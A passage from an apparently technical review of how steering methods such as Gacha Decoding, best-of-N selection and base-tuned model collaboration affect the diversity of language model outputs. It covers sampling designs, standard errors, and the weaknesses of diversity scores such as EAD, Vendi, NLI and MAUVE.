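3. The model lists options for the next decision with the earlier picks in view. A story set in ancient Rome can then get a gladiator or a plot in the senate.
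4. After the last decision, the model proposes eight overall approaches, and the generator picks one.
5. A fresh call to the model writes the response from the request and all the picks.

The method makes seven model calls for each chat response instead of one. Four decisions with 24 options each and eight final approaches give about 2.7 million possible paths, although many will lead to similar responses. In effect, the method writes a new prompt around the request for every response, so its diversity scores measure how much responses vary when only the request stays fixed.

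For Claude Opus 4.8, with 256 responses per request, the researchers report these quality-gated scores and pass rates:

| Method | Chat score | Chat pass rate | Story score | Story pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.84 | 95% | 5.53 | 80% |
| Random string | 2.89 | 98% | 6.14 | 97% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 4.10 | 95% | 6.91 | 47% |
| Persona | 5.54 | 94% | 8.37 | 84% |
| List | 7.87 | 89% | 5.65 | 19% |
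| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 80% | 11.84 | 98% |

Gacha Decoding's largest gain among the study's twelve combinations of model and task is on chat, where it scores 7.1 times as high as direct sampling. On stories, it scores about twice as high as direct sampling for all four models.

A judge model marked each chat response as a valid answer or not, and 79.5% of the Gacha Decoding responses passed, compared with 94.8% for direct sampling. The chat scores exclude invalid responses, but an operator who returned every Gacha response would give users an invalid answer about one time in five. On stories, Gacha Decoding had the highest pass rate of all the methods. Only 19% of the stories from list prompting passed, probably because the model had to fit eight stories into one reply.

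The story scores may overstate variety in aspects that the prompts didn't mention. The researchers measured diversity on eight attributes, including genre, setting and narrator, and named those attributes in the prompts for every method, which keeps the comparison between methods fair.

The method depended on the random number generator. When Opus 4.8 made the "random" choices from its own lists, the chat score with 128 responses fell from 10.61 to 5.34, because the model kept choosing options near the middle of the list. With real random numbers, the method also worked under greedy decoding, where GPT-OSS had a chat score of 9.62, compared with 10.08 at temperature 1.

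Gacha Decoding does not preserve the base model's distribution and isn't meant to. Suppose the base model uses a certain plot once in 10,000 stories. If that plot appears in a list of 24, the generator picks it one time in 24, which makes it about 400 times as common. When asked for a horror story about a Singapore apartment, Opus 4.8 wrote several second-person stories with Gacha Decoding and none in 256 attempts with any other method. This helps someone looking for ideas, but it seriously distorts the results for someone who wants to sample the base model's usual output with little compute.

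### Varied prompts before best-of-N

Varied prompts can also help an operator who wants one good answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* argues theoretically that best-of-N makes fewer errors when its candidates come from varied prompts than when they all come from one prompt.

Suppose a programming problem can be worded in two ways. With one wording, the model solves it half the time, and with the other it never does. If an operator who doesn't know this picks one wording at random and draws ten candidates with it, all ten fail about 50% of the time, almost always because the operator picked the bad wording. If the software instead picks a wording at random for each candidate, all ten fail only 5.6% of the time. If the operator knew the good wording and always used it, all ten would fail only 0.1% of the time. Varying the prompt protects against a bad choice,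 so it helps only if the variations differ in how well they work and don't make the model worse on average. The paper calls this a trade-off between diversity and fidelity. It also finds that the diversity may vanish if the operator takes a majority vote instead of choosing the best candidate.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified Sampling Improves Scaling LLM inference*, an earlier version of the work, drew ten programs per problem from GPT-3.5-turbo. With a fixed prompt, at least one program passed all the tests on 20.5% of problems. Adding a random role such as "mentor" or "innovator" raised this to 31.5%, and a random coding instruction raised it to 30.5%. Random lines from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" did just as well, at 31.0%, so the added text doesn't have to be relevant to the problem. (The table's caption gives the benchmark as HumanEval, but the figures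 match the gain that the text reports for another benchmark, APPS.)

These experiments counted a problem as solved if any candidate passed the hidden tests. A real reward model might not score that candidate highest, so the practical gain could be smaller. The pass rates also don't measure the diversity of the answers that best-of-N returns. In the sixteen-persona example, if each persona supplies one candidate, the candidates always include all sixteen plots. If a reward model then picks the same plot every time, the effective number of plots for that request falls from 16 to 1.

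### Whether prompting can undo narrowing from training

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity in post-training "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Prompting results seem to contradict this, but the experiments changed different things. Their Olmo 3 study suppressed the model's written reasoning before the answer, and the diversity of repeated answers barely changed. Geng and colleagues also did not change the weights, but they gave the model a new prompt wrapper for each response, and diversity rose severalfold.

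Both results can be true, because training can concentrate the responses to one fixed prompt on a few answers while leaving the model able to write many others when prompted differently. The Olmo 3 experiment supports the narrower conclusion that switching off the reasoning doesn't restore diversity. The chat-template results are more direct evidence against the broad claim, because removing the template while keeping the wrapper fixed raised diversity, though it also lowered quality somewhat.

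The prompting studies show that further training need not reduce the diversity a prompt can draw out. Across five Qwen 3.5 models, those that followed instructions better generally gave less varied chat responses under direct sampling but more varied ones under Gacha Decoding. The studies don't show that the original diversity has come back, because Geng and colleagues compared their method with ordinary sampling from the same trained models and did not include the pretrained versions. Higher scores also don't mean that each kind of answer has regained its former frequency, since Gacha Decoding gives every listed option the same chance.

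If the pretrained model is still available, an operator can use it directly. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the pretrained Llama-3-8B with its instruction-tuned version. In ten responses per prompt, the pretrained model gave 8.13 distinct answers on average and the tuned model 2.58, but the tuned model's average reward was much higher (7.62 against 1.28). The paper's method, BACo, switches between the two models as it generates a response. In the best version, the tuned model supplies the next token if its top choice is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the pretrained model supplies the token if it is uncertain, meaning its most likely token falls below a set probability.

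Human raters found BACo's sets of responses more diverse than the tuned model's in 79% of comparisons on one benchmark and 64% on another. They also rated BACo's responses higher in quality. The researchers had matched the two systems on automatic quality scores of about 5.9, well below the 7.62 from the earlier test, so the raters may not have seen the tuned model at its best. Unlike varied personas or Gacha Decoding, BACo raises diversity without changing the request or the wrapper. But it needs a pretrained counterpart to the tuned model, which companies that sell closed models rarely offer.

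## Drawing samples so that narrowing shows

To measure how a steering method changes diversity, we need a grid of responses with one row per prompt and one column per independent run. We make one grid with the steered system and another with the base model, using the same prompts for both, which is called a crossed design. Variation along a row measures within-prompt diversity, and variation down a column measures across-prompt diversity. Averaging over several columns makes the across-prompt estimate steadier.

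### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts, including plenty of open-ended ones that have several good answers.
2. Run the whole steered system K times on each prompt with fresh randomness. Under best-of-16, each run needs 16 new candidates.
3. Run the base model K times on the same prompts, with the same temperature, length limit and wrapper (unless the wrapper is the method under test).
4. Compute the diversity of each row for both systems and subtract, so that each prompt yields one difference.
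5. Average the differences, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling prompts, not responses.

Step 3 is harder when an outside company runs the model. Schaeffer and colleagues sampled 15 commercial models at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Anthropic advises against setting both through its interface, so they set only the temperature for Anthropic's models. By the time they tested a second wording of a prompt, the providers had withdrawn two of the 15 models. It is safest to collect both grids within the same few days and to record the exact model identifiers.

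### Choosing prompts

A prompt with one right answer can't show a loss of good alternatives. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to pick suitable requests from logs of real conversations. A request had to allow several distinct answers, call for ordinary English text and ask for one clear thing. For example, "Recommend a reliable espresso machine" passes, but "espresso machine" does not. The researchers labelled 100 of the requests by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 85 of them, so an automatic filter still needs checking. Handwritten prompts also need checking. When Liu and colleagues reused the benchmark's 100 handwritten prompts, they dropped four that asked for more than one answer and four that did not have several correct answers.

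The base model also has to give more than one answer in practice. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, eight of the NoveltyBench researchers named eight different cars, while GPT-4o named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five responses the paper prints. If GPT-4o is the base model, steering can remove almost no diversity on this prompt.

We can't predict which prompts have this problem from how open-ended they seem to people. *Artificial Hivemind* had three people judge each of 100 requests and called a request highly open-ended if any of the three thought it had more than 20 reasonable answers. Across 42 models, the average similarity between responses was 0.800 for the highly open-ended requests, only slightly below the 0.837 for the others.

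A pilot of a dozen or so base responses per prompt will show where the base model has room to narrow. If we use the pilot to decide which prompts to drop, we have to draw new base responses for the main comparison. Some prompts will have passed because their pilot responses happened to be unusually varied. Their next responses will tend to be less varied even without steering, and reusing the pilot responses as the baseline would make that decrease look like an effect of the method.

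Two other kinds of prompt are also useful in the set. Questions with one right answer, like the earlier one about the capital of France, can reveal a harmful rise in diversity. Requests with a short, known list of answers, such as "Output a random country in North America", allow exact counting without embeddings or a judge.

### How many prompts and how many runs

Responses to one prompt tell us about that prompt, so extra runs soon bring less than extra prompts do. Suppose the diversity score is the share of pairs whose plots differ, and that its true value varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.25. Suppose also that the chance variation on each prompt is what we would get from a system that picks one plot 86% of the time and another 14% of the time. The steered system's average score then has these standard errors:

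| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Total outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 800 | 0.026 |
| 200 | 16 | 3,200 | 0.020 |
| 800 | 4 | 3,200 | 0.013 |

Going from 4 runs per prompt to 16 quadruples the cost and removes only about a quarter of the error, while spending the same money on four times as many prompts halves the error. More runs per prompt still help if we want to describe what happened on a particular prompt or find answers that the base model gives only occasionally.

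To get a confidence interval, we bootstrap over prompts. We draw 200 differences at random, with replacement, from the 200 in step 4 and average them. We repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. The same resampling works for across-prompt diversity if we skip pairs made up of two copies of the same prompt.

Resampling the responses instead measures only how much the score would vary if we ran the same 200 prompts again. In the example with 16 runs, it would give a standard error of 0.009 instead of 0.020. It also biases the score, because the same response can be drawn more than once. With 16 responses, an average of one in 16 resampled pairs is a response and its own copy, which lowers measured diversity by about 6%.

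Published studies differ in what they treat as the sample. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) tests fine-tuned models on the 100 handwritten NoveltyBench prompts and gives 95% intervals over five random seeds. These intervals describe variation between runs on those prompts, and could be much too narrow for prompts in general. Schaeffer and colleagues had 9,000 responses to metaphor requests but treated their 12 topics as the sample. With 12 topics, the smallest possible p-value from a two-sided sign test is about 0.0005, when all 12 move in the same direction.

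Relying on a showcase prompt can mislead. The well-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a prompt for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues compared time with 11 other topics, including love, silence and food, and found that time had the lowest within-model diversity.

The average difference should be reported with the share of prompts on which diversity fell, because a method can reduce diversity on some prompts and increase it on others. Liu and colleagues compared the diversity coverage of 18 models on the 1,000 NoveltyBench prompts that came from chat logs. More than five models each led clearly on at least 5% of the prompts, and 30% of the prompts had no clear leader. The answers came from lists, not independent runs, but the difference between two systems could also vary by prompt in independent runs.

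### The commonest mistakes

Sampling one response per prompt can't show within-prompt diversity, but it is the normal way to test language models. Zhang and colleagues looked at 67 benchmark papers from two conferences and found that over 90% evaluated a single or best response. A team that adds a diversity score to an existing evaluation will therefore usually have only one response per prompt to score.

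**Measuring the N candidates.** Selection narrows the returned responses but leaves the candidates unchanged, so a diversity score computed on the candidates misses the narrowing. In the gift example, that score would stay at 2.80 effective kinds of answer, while the score for the best-of-16 winners falls to 1.14.

**A shared seed or cache.** Sampling software turns a starting number, the seed, into a stream of random numbers. If every run starts from the same seed, every run produces the same text. The error is harder to spot under best-of-N when the software gives the 16 candidates 16 different seeds but uses those same 16 seeds in every run. The candidates look varied, and the same one wins each time. A cache that stores finished responses and returns them when a request repeats has the same effect. (A cache that stores only the model's processing of the prompt is harmless, since the software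 still samples the response afresh.)

Word-for-word repeats of long responses at a temperature of 1 are a good warning sign of a fixed seed or a response cache. Short responses, such as mottos, can easily repeat without either. If the live service uses a fixed seed or a cache, its users do get identical answers, but the reward model isn't the cause, so the two effects need separate tests.

**Changing the temperature together with the method.** A higher temperature can hide a loss of diversity caused by selection. Suppose the average within-prompt distance is 0.20 both for the base model at a temperature of 0.7 and for best-of-16 at a temperature of 1. If the base model at 1 has a distance of 0.32, selection removed 0.12 and the higher temperature made up for it. To separate the effects, we run each temperature with and without the method. An operator who only wants to know how a new service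 compares with the old one can compare the two directly, but shouldn't attribute the result to selection.

*Artificial Hivemind* tests min-p sampling, which drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. The standard runs used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, while the min-p runs used a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 1, which turns top-p off. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of all three changes, and we can't tell how much of it was due to min-p.

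Temperature also changes how many responses make sense. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) took an unfinished text and tried possible next tokens, including ones far down the model's ranking. They let the model finish the text from each token and used a judge model to check whether the result was valid. Tokens that led to valid texts were mixed throughout the ranking with tokens that led to invalid ones. When the temperature rises, much of the probability that leaves the top tokens goes to invalid continuations. A steered system sampled at a higher temperature than its base can therefore score as more diverse partly because more of its responses make no sense.

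### What direct sampling costs

With 200 prompts, 16 outputs per prompt and N = 16, best-of-N needs 200 × 16 × 16 = 51,200 generations, and the base model needs another 3,200. Keeping only the 3,200 winners discards 48,000 candidates that hold useful information, since any 16 candidates for the same prompt could have formed a batch.

For best-of-N, we can draw one pool of M candidates per prompt, score each candidate once, and work out which candidates would win under every possible division of the pool into batches. We rank the pool by reward, with 1 as the best, and break ties at random. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a.

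The response of rank i wins a batch when the batch contains it and the other N−1 members all come from the M−i responses below it:

```
chance that the response of rank i wins
    =  C(M−i, N−1) / C(M, N)
```

Diversity requires two winners from two independent runs, which share no candidates. So we need the chance that one batch returns rank i and a second batch, with no members in common, returns rank j. Let i be the better of the two. The batch that returns j consists of j and N−1 responses from the M−j below it. All N of its members rank below i. That leaves M−i−N responses below i from which the other batch can take its N−1 losers. Dividing by the number of ways to pick two separate batches in order gives:

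```
chance that the first batch returns i and the second returns j
    =  C(M−j, N−1) × C(M−i−N, N−1)  /  [ C(M, N) × C(M−N, N) ]
```

The opposite order has the same chance, so we double it. The estimate of within-prompt diversity is then a weighted average over pairs in the pool:

```
estimated diversity of best-of-N for this prompt
    =  sum over all i < j of
       2 × (chance above) × (distance between responses i and j)
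```

A pool of four with N = 2 is small enough to check by hand. There are three ways to split it into two batches:

| Split | Winners |
|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1 and 3 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 1 and 2 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 1 and 2 |

The winners are ranks 1 and 2 with probability 2/3, and ranks 1 and 3 with probability 1/3. The formula gives the same probabilities, since each pair can occur in two orders. For ranks 1 and 2 it gives 2 × 1 / (6 × 1), or 1/3, for each order, and for ranks 1 and 3 it gives 1/6 for each order.

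Suppose these four are lighthouse stories. The top two use the letter in the bottle, the third is about a shipwreck and the fourth is about an inheritance. Five of the six pairs in the pool have different plots, so the base model's estimated diversity is 0.83. For best-of-2, only the pair of ranks 1 and 3 has different plots, so the estimate is 0.33. Both estimates come from the same four stories, so the base model doesn't need a separate grid.

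### How large the pool should be

The method draws two batches of N with no candidates in common, so the pool size M must be at least 2N. The estimate is then correct on average, because two such batches from a pool of independent responses are equivalent to two ordinary runs.

A small pool makes the estimate noisy. At M = 32 and N = 16, the two batches use up the whole pool, so the top response always wins one of them. The second-ranked response wins the other batch 52% of the time, and about 96% of the weight falls on four comparisons, between the top response and each of the next four. An unusual top response therefore skews the score for that prompt. Averaging over many prompts can smooth this out, but the score for a single prompt is too noisy to support conclusions.

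Using the first formula twice, as though the two winners came from unrelated pools, causes a different error. The batches can then overlap, so the same response can win both and count as a pair with zero distance. This happens 39% of the time in the pool of four. With N = 16, it happens 34% of the time at M = 32 and about 3% at M = 256. This error exaggerates the narrowing, most of all in small pools.

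M = 64 is a reasonable choice for N = 16. It requires 12,800 generations for 200 prompts, a quarter of what the direct design needs. The pool holds four separate batches, and averaging over every way of forming them is at least as precise as running best-of-16 four times. The formula is also the better choice when 256 candidates per prompt have already been generated, because it makes fuller use of them than keeping the original 16 batches would.

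The pair formula suits scores that are averages over pairs, such as embedding distance or the share of pairs with different plots. A count of the different answers in ten outputs depends on all ten together, so it needs ten separate batches, or at least 160 candidates at N = 16. The single-winner formula is still useful for categories, because adding up the chances of winning for all responses with a given plot estimates how often best-of-N returns that plot.

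Soft best-of-N fits the same scheme if we add the random numbers to the rewards before ranking, and repeat this a few times with new random numbers. Reward-guided decoding and prompting don't fit it, because a pool of finished base responses can't show what text those methods would have produced. A pool also can't reveal a seed or cache fault in the live system, so running that system on 10 or 20 prompts is worth doing to see whether the resulting estimate agrees with the one from the pool.

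### Two controls

The first control draws N candidates but returns one at random instead of using the reward model, so the output is an ordinary base response. Its diversity must match the base model's, apart from sampling error. If it doesn't, something other than the reward differs between the two grids, such as the temperature, the wrapper or the length limit. The equivalent control for reward-guided decoding sets the reward weight to zero, and the one for prompting sends the plain request through the same software.

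The control may not reveal that every run is reusing the same 16 candidates. If the picker chooses afresh each time, two runs return the same response only one time in 16, so diversity falls by about 6%, which is easy to miss. With a real reward model, the same fault would produce the same response every time. So we should also check that separate runs don't share candidates.

The other control uses several wordings of one request. Suppose a steered system always returns the same story for one exact wording, but a different story if the user writes "a tale about a man who keeps a lighthouse". Its within-prompt diversity is zero, but users who word the request differently would still get different stories. If the stories are also alike across wordings, the loss of diversity affects many more users.

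*Artificial Hivemind* provides reference values for models without added steering. GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases for each of 30 prompts, and a judge model checked that they kept the original meaning. Each of 42 models then gave 20 responses to every version. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same original wording and 0.781 between responses to the original and to its paraphrases. Rewording therefore increased the average distance by only 0.04, from 0.179 to 0.219. When Zhang and colleagues gave three models a new paraphrase for each of eight responses, the number of different answers also rose only slightly.

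The rewordings have to be neutral, because wordings that push for originality are a form of steering, and using them as a control would mix two methods. For thirteen of the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, most measures barely changed when "a metaphor about time" became "a metaphor involving time". They also tried five wordings that pushed for originality, such as telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. These changed the typical response length to between 0.74 and 3.01 times the original. Under the strongest of them, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a labelling model could classify.

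### How two benchmarks draw their samples

Someone who doesn't want to write a prompt set can borrow one. NoveltyBench and Artificial Hivemind both draw repeated, independent responses to the same prompt, but they divide their effort differently:

| | NoveltyBench | *Artificial Hivemind* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 handwritten, 1,000 from chat logs | 100 from chat logs |
| Responses per prompt and model | 10 | 50 |
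| Settings | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9, at most 2,048 tokens |
| Pairs per prompt | 45 | 1,225 |
| Main measure | Number of different answers | Average embedding similarity |
| Human answers | 8 for each handwritten prompt | None |

NoveltyBench is better for detecting a small average change. Under the assumptions behind the earlier table of standard errors, its 1,100 prompts with 10 responses each would give a standard error of 0.009, compared with 0.026 for Artificial Hivemind's 100 prompts with 50 responses each. Artificial Hivemind is better for showing what happened on a single prompt. If the base model gives a certain answer 5% of the time, 50 responses have a 92% chance of including it, compared with 40% for 10 responses. If a method removed such minority answers, the loss would be visible on individual prompts with 50 responses, but only in the average with 10.

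Zhang and colleagues compared models with eight people. They also used eight responses from each model, because the number of different answers grows with the number of responses. The eight people were all researchers on the paper, and Zhang and colleagues treat the variety of their answers as a rough lower limit for people in general.

Both studies mainly compare models with one another. NoveltyBench's prompting test comes closest to comparing a steered system with its own base. Three models answered the handwritten prompts with and without an instruction to give each user a novel answer, and the instruction helped only marginally. In another condition, the models could see their earlier answers and were asked for a different one each time. This brought them roughly level with the human writers, but each response depends on the earlier ones, so the responses can't serve as independent runs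 in a grid.

Neither NoveltyBench nor Artificial Hivemind tested best-of-N or reward-guided decoding. Running best-of-16 directly would take 176,000 generations per model at NoveltyBench's scale and 80,000 at Artificial Hivemind's. If the score is an average over pairs, a pool of 64 candidates per prompt is enough, and the totals fall to 70,400 and 6,400. Counting different answers in ten, as NoveltyBench does, would take at least 160 candidates per prompt, which brings its total back to 176,000.

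## Choosing scores and recognising those that hide narrowing

After collecting a grid of repeated responses, we turn each row into a number. The common scores are sensitive to different things, such as repeated words, similar meanings or contradictory statements. Several also change just because responses get longer, and some can rise while the responses to a prompt become nearly identical in content.

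### Counting different words

The type-token ratio divides the number of different words by the total number of words. Distinct n-grams does the same for runs of n words, and Kirk and colleagues average it over runs of one to five. Both scores are calculated over the whole set of responses, whereas the ARGS repetition metric is calculated for one response at a time.

Both ratios fall as a set grows, because common words keep coming back. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) tries to correct for this:

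```
EAD  =  U / ( V × [ 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T ] )
```

U is the number of different runs in the set, T is the total number of runs, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different items expected after T random draws from V equally likely ones, so a set with as much variety as random draws scores 1.

The correction works only if V matches the range of words that the writer really uses. Karouzos and colleagues set V to the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, which for current models is often 100,000 or more. Suppose a writer picks single words at random from a list of only 1,000:

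| Words in the set | Type-token ratio | EAD with V = 100,000 | EAD with V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 8,000 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The writer behaves identically in all three rows, but with V at 100,000 the corrected score falls almost as fast as the uncorrected one. Real writers' scores fall more slowly because they keep introducing rarer words. The effect is the same whether the extra words come from longer responses or more responses. For a fair comparison, we need the same number of responses from both systems, cut to the same length.

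Kirk and colleagues warn that most diversity scores change with text length, and that models trained with RLHF tend to write longer texts. When they tried their scores on general instructions instead of summaries, they saw no meaningful differences between models. They suspect the scores suit short texts better than long ones.

Word counts can also reach a ceiling, above which they can't register more variety. The supervised summarisation model had about the same EAD within posts as across posts, and Kirk and colleagues think the score was already close to the maximum.

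Even when responses are the same length, word counts don't distinguish new ideas from new phrasing. Sixteen retellings of the letter-in-the-bottle story would score very well if each used different vocabulary.

### Averaging distances between embeddings

Mean embedding distance, the score used for most of the figures so far, avoids part of this problem because paraphrases get similar embeddings. It is also an average over pairs of responses, so drawing more responses makes it more precise without changing its expected value.

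Text length affects an embedding-based score when the encoder, the model that produces the embeddings, cuts off long texts. Karouzos and colleagues used all-mpnet-base-v2, which by default processes only the first 384 word pieces of a text, or roughly 300 English words. Their stories averaged about 700 words across the models. Unless the researchers changed that setting, two stories that differ only in their second halves would count as nearly the same.

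An average over pairs also gives little weight to rare answers. Suppose a base model uses each of two main plots 45% of the time and each of ten others 1% of the time, and a steered system keeps only the two main ones:

| Score | Base model | Steered system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs whose plots differ | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Effective number of plots | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Different plots in 16 responses, on average | 3.5 | 2.0 |
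| Plots the system can produce | 12 | 2 |

Ten of the twelve plots have gone, but the pair score has dropped by only 16%.

### The Vendi score

The Vendi score converts the same table of similarities into an effective number of dissimilar texts. "2.6 distinct stories out of 16" is easier to understand than "a distance of 0.20". Mean distance and the Vendi score can rank sets differently. Eight copies each of two unrelated stories have a mean distance of 0.53 and a Vendi score of 2. Sixteen stories that all lie 0.32 apart have a lower mean distance but a higher Vendi score, about 4.2, because many small differences add up. If those differences are only in wording, the Vendi score overstates the variety of ideas.

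The scores also diverge on real data. Karouzos and colleagues compared the pretrained Olmo 3 checkpoint with the final Think checkpoint, one of the two fully trained versions, on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Mean distance fell from 0.32 to 0.15, while the Vendi score fell only from 2.2 to 2.0.

The Vendi score also rises with the number of responses. If every pair of responses is 0.32 apart, the score is 2.3 for 4 responses, 4.2 for 16 and 6.9 for 64. So a Vendi score means little unless the number of responses is also given, and comparing 16 responses from one system with 10 from another favours the first system.

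Karouzos and colleagues point out that their Vendi scores and mean distances use the same embeddings, so agreement between them is expected and isn't independent confirmation. If the encoder places two different plots close together, both scores will be too low.

### Scoring contradictions

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier estimates the probabilities that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of responses, the diversity score subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication in each direction, then averages the two results. The score is 1 minus the mean of these averages over all pairs. It is near 0 if the responses all imply one another, near 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if they contradict each other more often than they imply each other.

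Scoring diversity by how often responses contradict each other can reward trivial differences. If one story says the keeper is sixty and another says he is seventy, the classifier may report a contradiction, even if both men find the same letter in the same bottle. Two stories with nothing in common don't contradict each other, so sixteen bottle stories with clashing details could outscore sixteen different plots.

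The classifiers were trained on single sentences, so researchers have to decide which sentences of a long response to compare. Kirk and colleagues sample sentences from each response, while Karouzos and colleagues match them by position, the first with the first and the second with the second. If two responses contain the same story but one opens with "Here is your story", every later sentence in that response moves down one place. Matching by position then pairs different sentences of the story, so the two responses look different.

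Wrong answers can also raise the NLI score. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the Think checkpoint's written reasoning, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 93% to 75%. Its NLI score rose from 0.70 to 0.87, while embedding distance stayed at 0.05. They attribute the rise to varied mistakes rather than varied correct methods.

The score may also miss a large loss of diversity. In the main summarisation experiment by Kirk and colleagues, it did not differ meaningfully between the supervised and RLHF models, although the other two scores were much lower for the RLHF model's summaries of the same post.

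### Asking a judge to count the answers

The most direct score is the number of different answers to a prompt. To count them, we give a judge model the responses and a rule for when two count as the same, such as sharing a plot. The judge commonly compares each new response with one example from each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

We can choose a rule that fits the purpose, but the result also depends on the judge's errors. Suppose the judge gets 5% of its comparisons wrong, independently of one another. If all 16 stories share one plot, the count will average about 1.5 plots, because one mistaken "different" is enough to start a second group. If all 16 plots differ, the count will average about 12, because each new story is compared with many others and any of those comparisons can produce a false match. These errors make the difference between a varied system and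 a narrow one look smaller than it is. We can estimate the error rates by labelling about a hundred pairs by hand.

The table of rare plots suggests that counts grow with the number of responses, since the base model produces 3.5 plots in 16 responses but 6.7 in 64. Longer responses give the judge more details to disagree about, so the rule should specify which details to ignore.

### MAUVE and the trouble with pools

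Every score above can be applied to the responses to one prompt. MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare machine-written with human-written text, needs two whole collections. To check a steered system, we would compare its collection with the base model's:

1. Embed all the texts and sort them into clusters of similar ones.
2. Work out the share of each collection that falls in each cluster.
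3. Mix the two sets of shares in varying proportions, and compute the KL divergence of each collection from each mixture.
4. Turn each divergence into a number between 0 and 1 by taking the exponential of minus 5 times the divergence. Plot the two numbers against each other as the mixture changes, and measure the area under the curve.

The result is 1 if the collections have the same share in every cluster, and it approaches 0 as they separate. The clusters contain no record of which prompt each text answered. If every possible answer has its own cluster, the three earlier cases with two prompts come out like this:

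| Case | Change from the base model | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Two answers to each prompt become one | 1.00 |
| (b) | One answer to each prompt becomes two | 1.00 |
| (c) | The answers C and D disappear | 0.28 |

MAUVE detects the missing answers in case (c) but gives a perfect score in case (a), where the method has lost all its within-prompt diversity. The KL divergence between pools also fails to detect this loss, as shown earlier.

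A low MAUVE score doesn't establish narrowing either, because it would also fall if the steered system wrote in a new style or told a wider range of stories than the base model. MAUVE is useful for testing whether the overall mix of outputs has changed.

Running MAUVE separately on each prompt would solve the pooling problem but is rarely practical, because its developers recommend a few thousand texts per collection. With small collections, two samples from the same model can score well below 1.

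### What the best-of-2 watermarking result shows

The watermarking study by Verma and colleagues is a good example of a conclusion that outruns its score. They found that watermarks made models less truthful and less safe, and that sampling two to four watermarked candidates and keeping the one with the highest reward largely repaired the damage. To check that this hadn't reduced variety, they computed type-token ratios over whole evaluation sets:

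| Model | Watermark | Without selection | Best-of-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gumbel | 0.1000 | 0.1034 | +3.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KGW | 0.1025 | 0.1056 | +3.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Gumbel | 0.1201 | 0.1132 | −5.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | KGW | 0.1230 | 0.1184 | −3.7% |

KGW is a watermark that raises the probability of a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary at each step. Under both watermarks, the ratio rose for one model and fell for the other. Verma and colleagues interpret this as preserved diversity.

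The figures show that best-of-2 didn't drastically shrink the vocabulary of the pooled outputs. The small changes are hard to interpret, because the table gives neither output lengths nor margins of error. The number of different words in a text grows roughly with the square root of its length. By that rule, outputs 6% or 7% shorter would raise the ratio from 0.1000 to 0.1034, and outputs 13% longer would lower it from 0.1201 to 0.1132. If the reward model gave higher scores to shorter answers from Llama and longer ones from Phi, the table would look much the same.

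The Gumbel rows are also hard to interpret because the table doesn't specify which version of the watermark produced the figures without selection. The ordinary Gumbel watermark would make all the candidates for a prompt identical, so Verma and colleagues added a random draw at each step. Their version flattens the model's probabilities. In their two-token example, a token with a probability of 0.9 comes up only about 82% of the time. Flattening would tend to increase variety, so if the figures without selection come from the ordinary watermark, the comparison combines this effect with that of selection.

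The experiment can't answer three questions that the broader claim depends on.

The researchers did not score multiple winners for the same prompt. Suppose the base model uses two plots equally often and the reward model always prefers one of them. Best-of-2 then returns the preferred plot 75% of the time, and the chance that two users get different plots falls from 50% to 37.5%. A vocabulary count over hundreds of unrelated prompts would barely change.

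Even if a proper within-prompt test found little loss of diversity at N = 2, that would be weak evidence about best-of-16, because two candidates allow only mild selection. In the earlier gift example, best-of-2 kept most of the variety and best-of-16 lost nearly all of it.

**What happens without a watermark.** Both columns come from watermarked models, so the table doesn't compare best-of-2 with the original model.

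The paper offers three explanations for why diversity survives: the watermark's randomness varies the words from prompt to prompt, a second candidate can restore words the watermark suppressed, and high-reward responses may have rich vocabularies. The first applies equally to both columns, so it can't explain a difference between them. The experiment doesn't test the other two.

A better test would use the crossed design described earlier, with a baseline of single draws from the same watermarked model. A second baseline of single draws from the unwatermarked model would show the combined effect of watermark and selection.

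### When scores disagree on the same outputs

The Olmo 3 study provides some of the best available evidence about scores because Karouzos and colleagues applied several of them to the same outputs. However, it concerns training, so it can't show how much any steering method narrows responses.

The researchers tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and the researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. All the checkpoints descend from one pretrained model through three lines of training. The Think line was trained to reason before answering, the Instruct line was trained to answer directly, and the RL-Zero line applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. The researchers removed the written reasoning before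 scoring.

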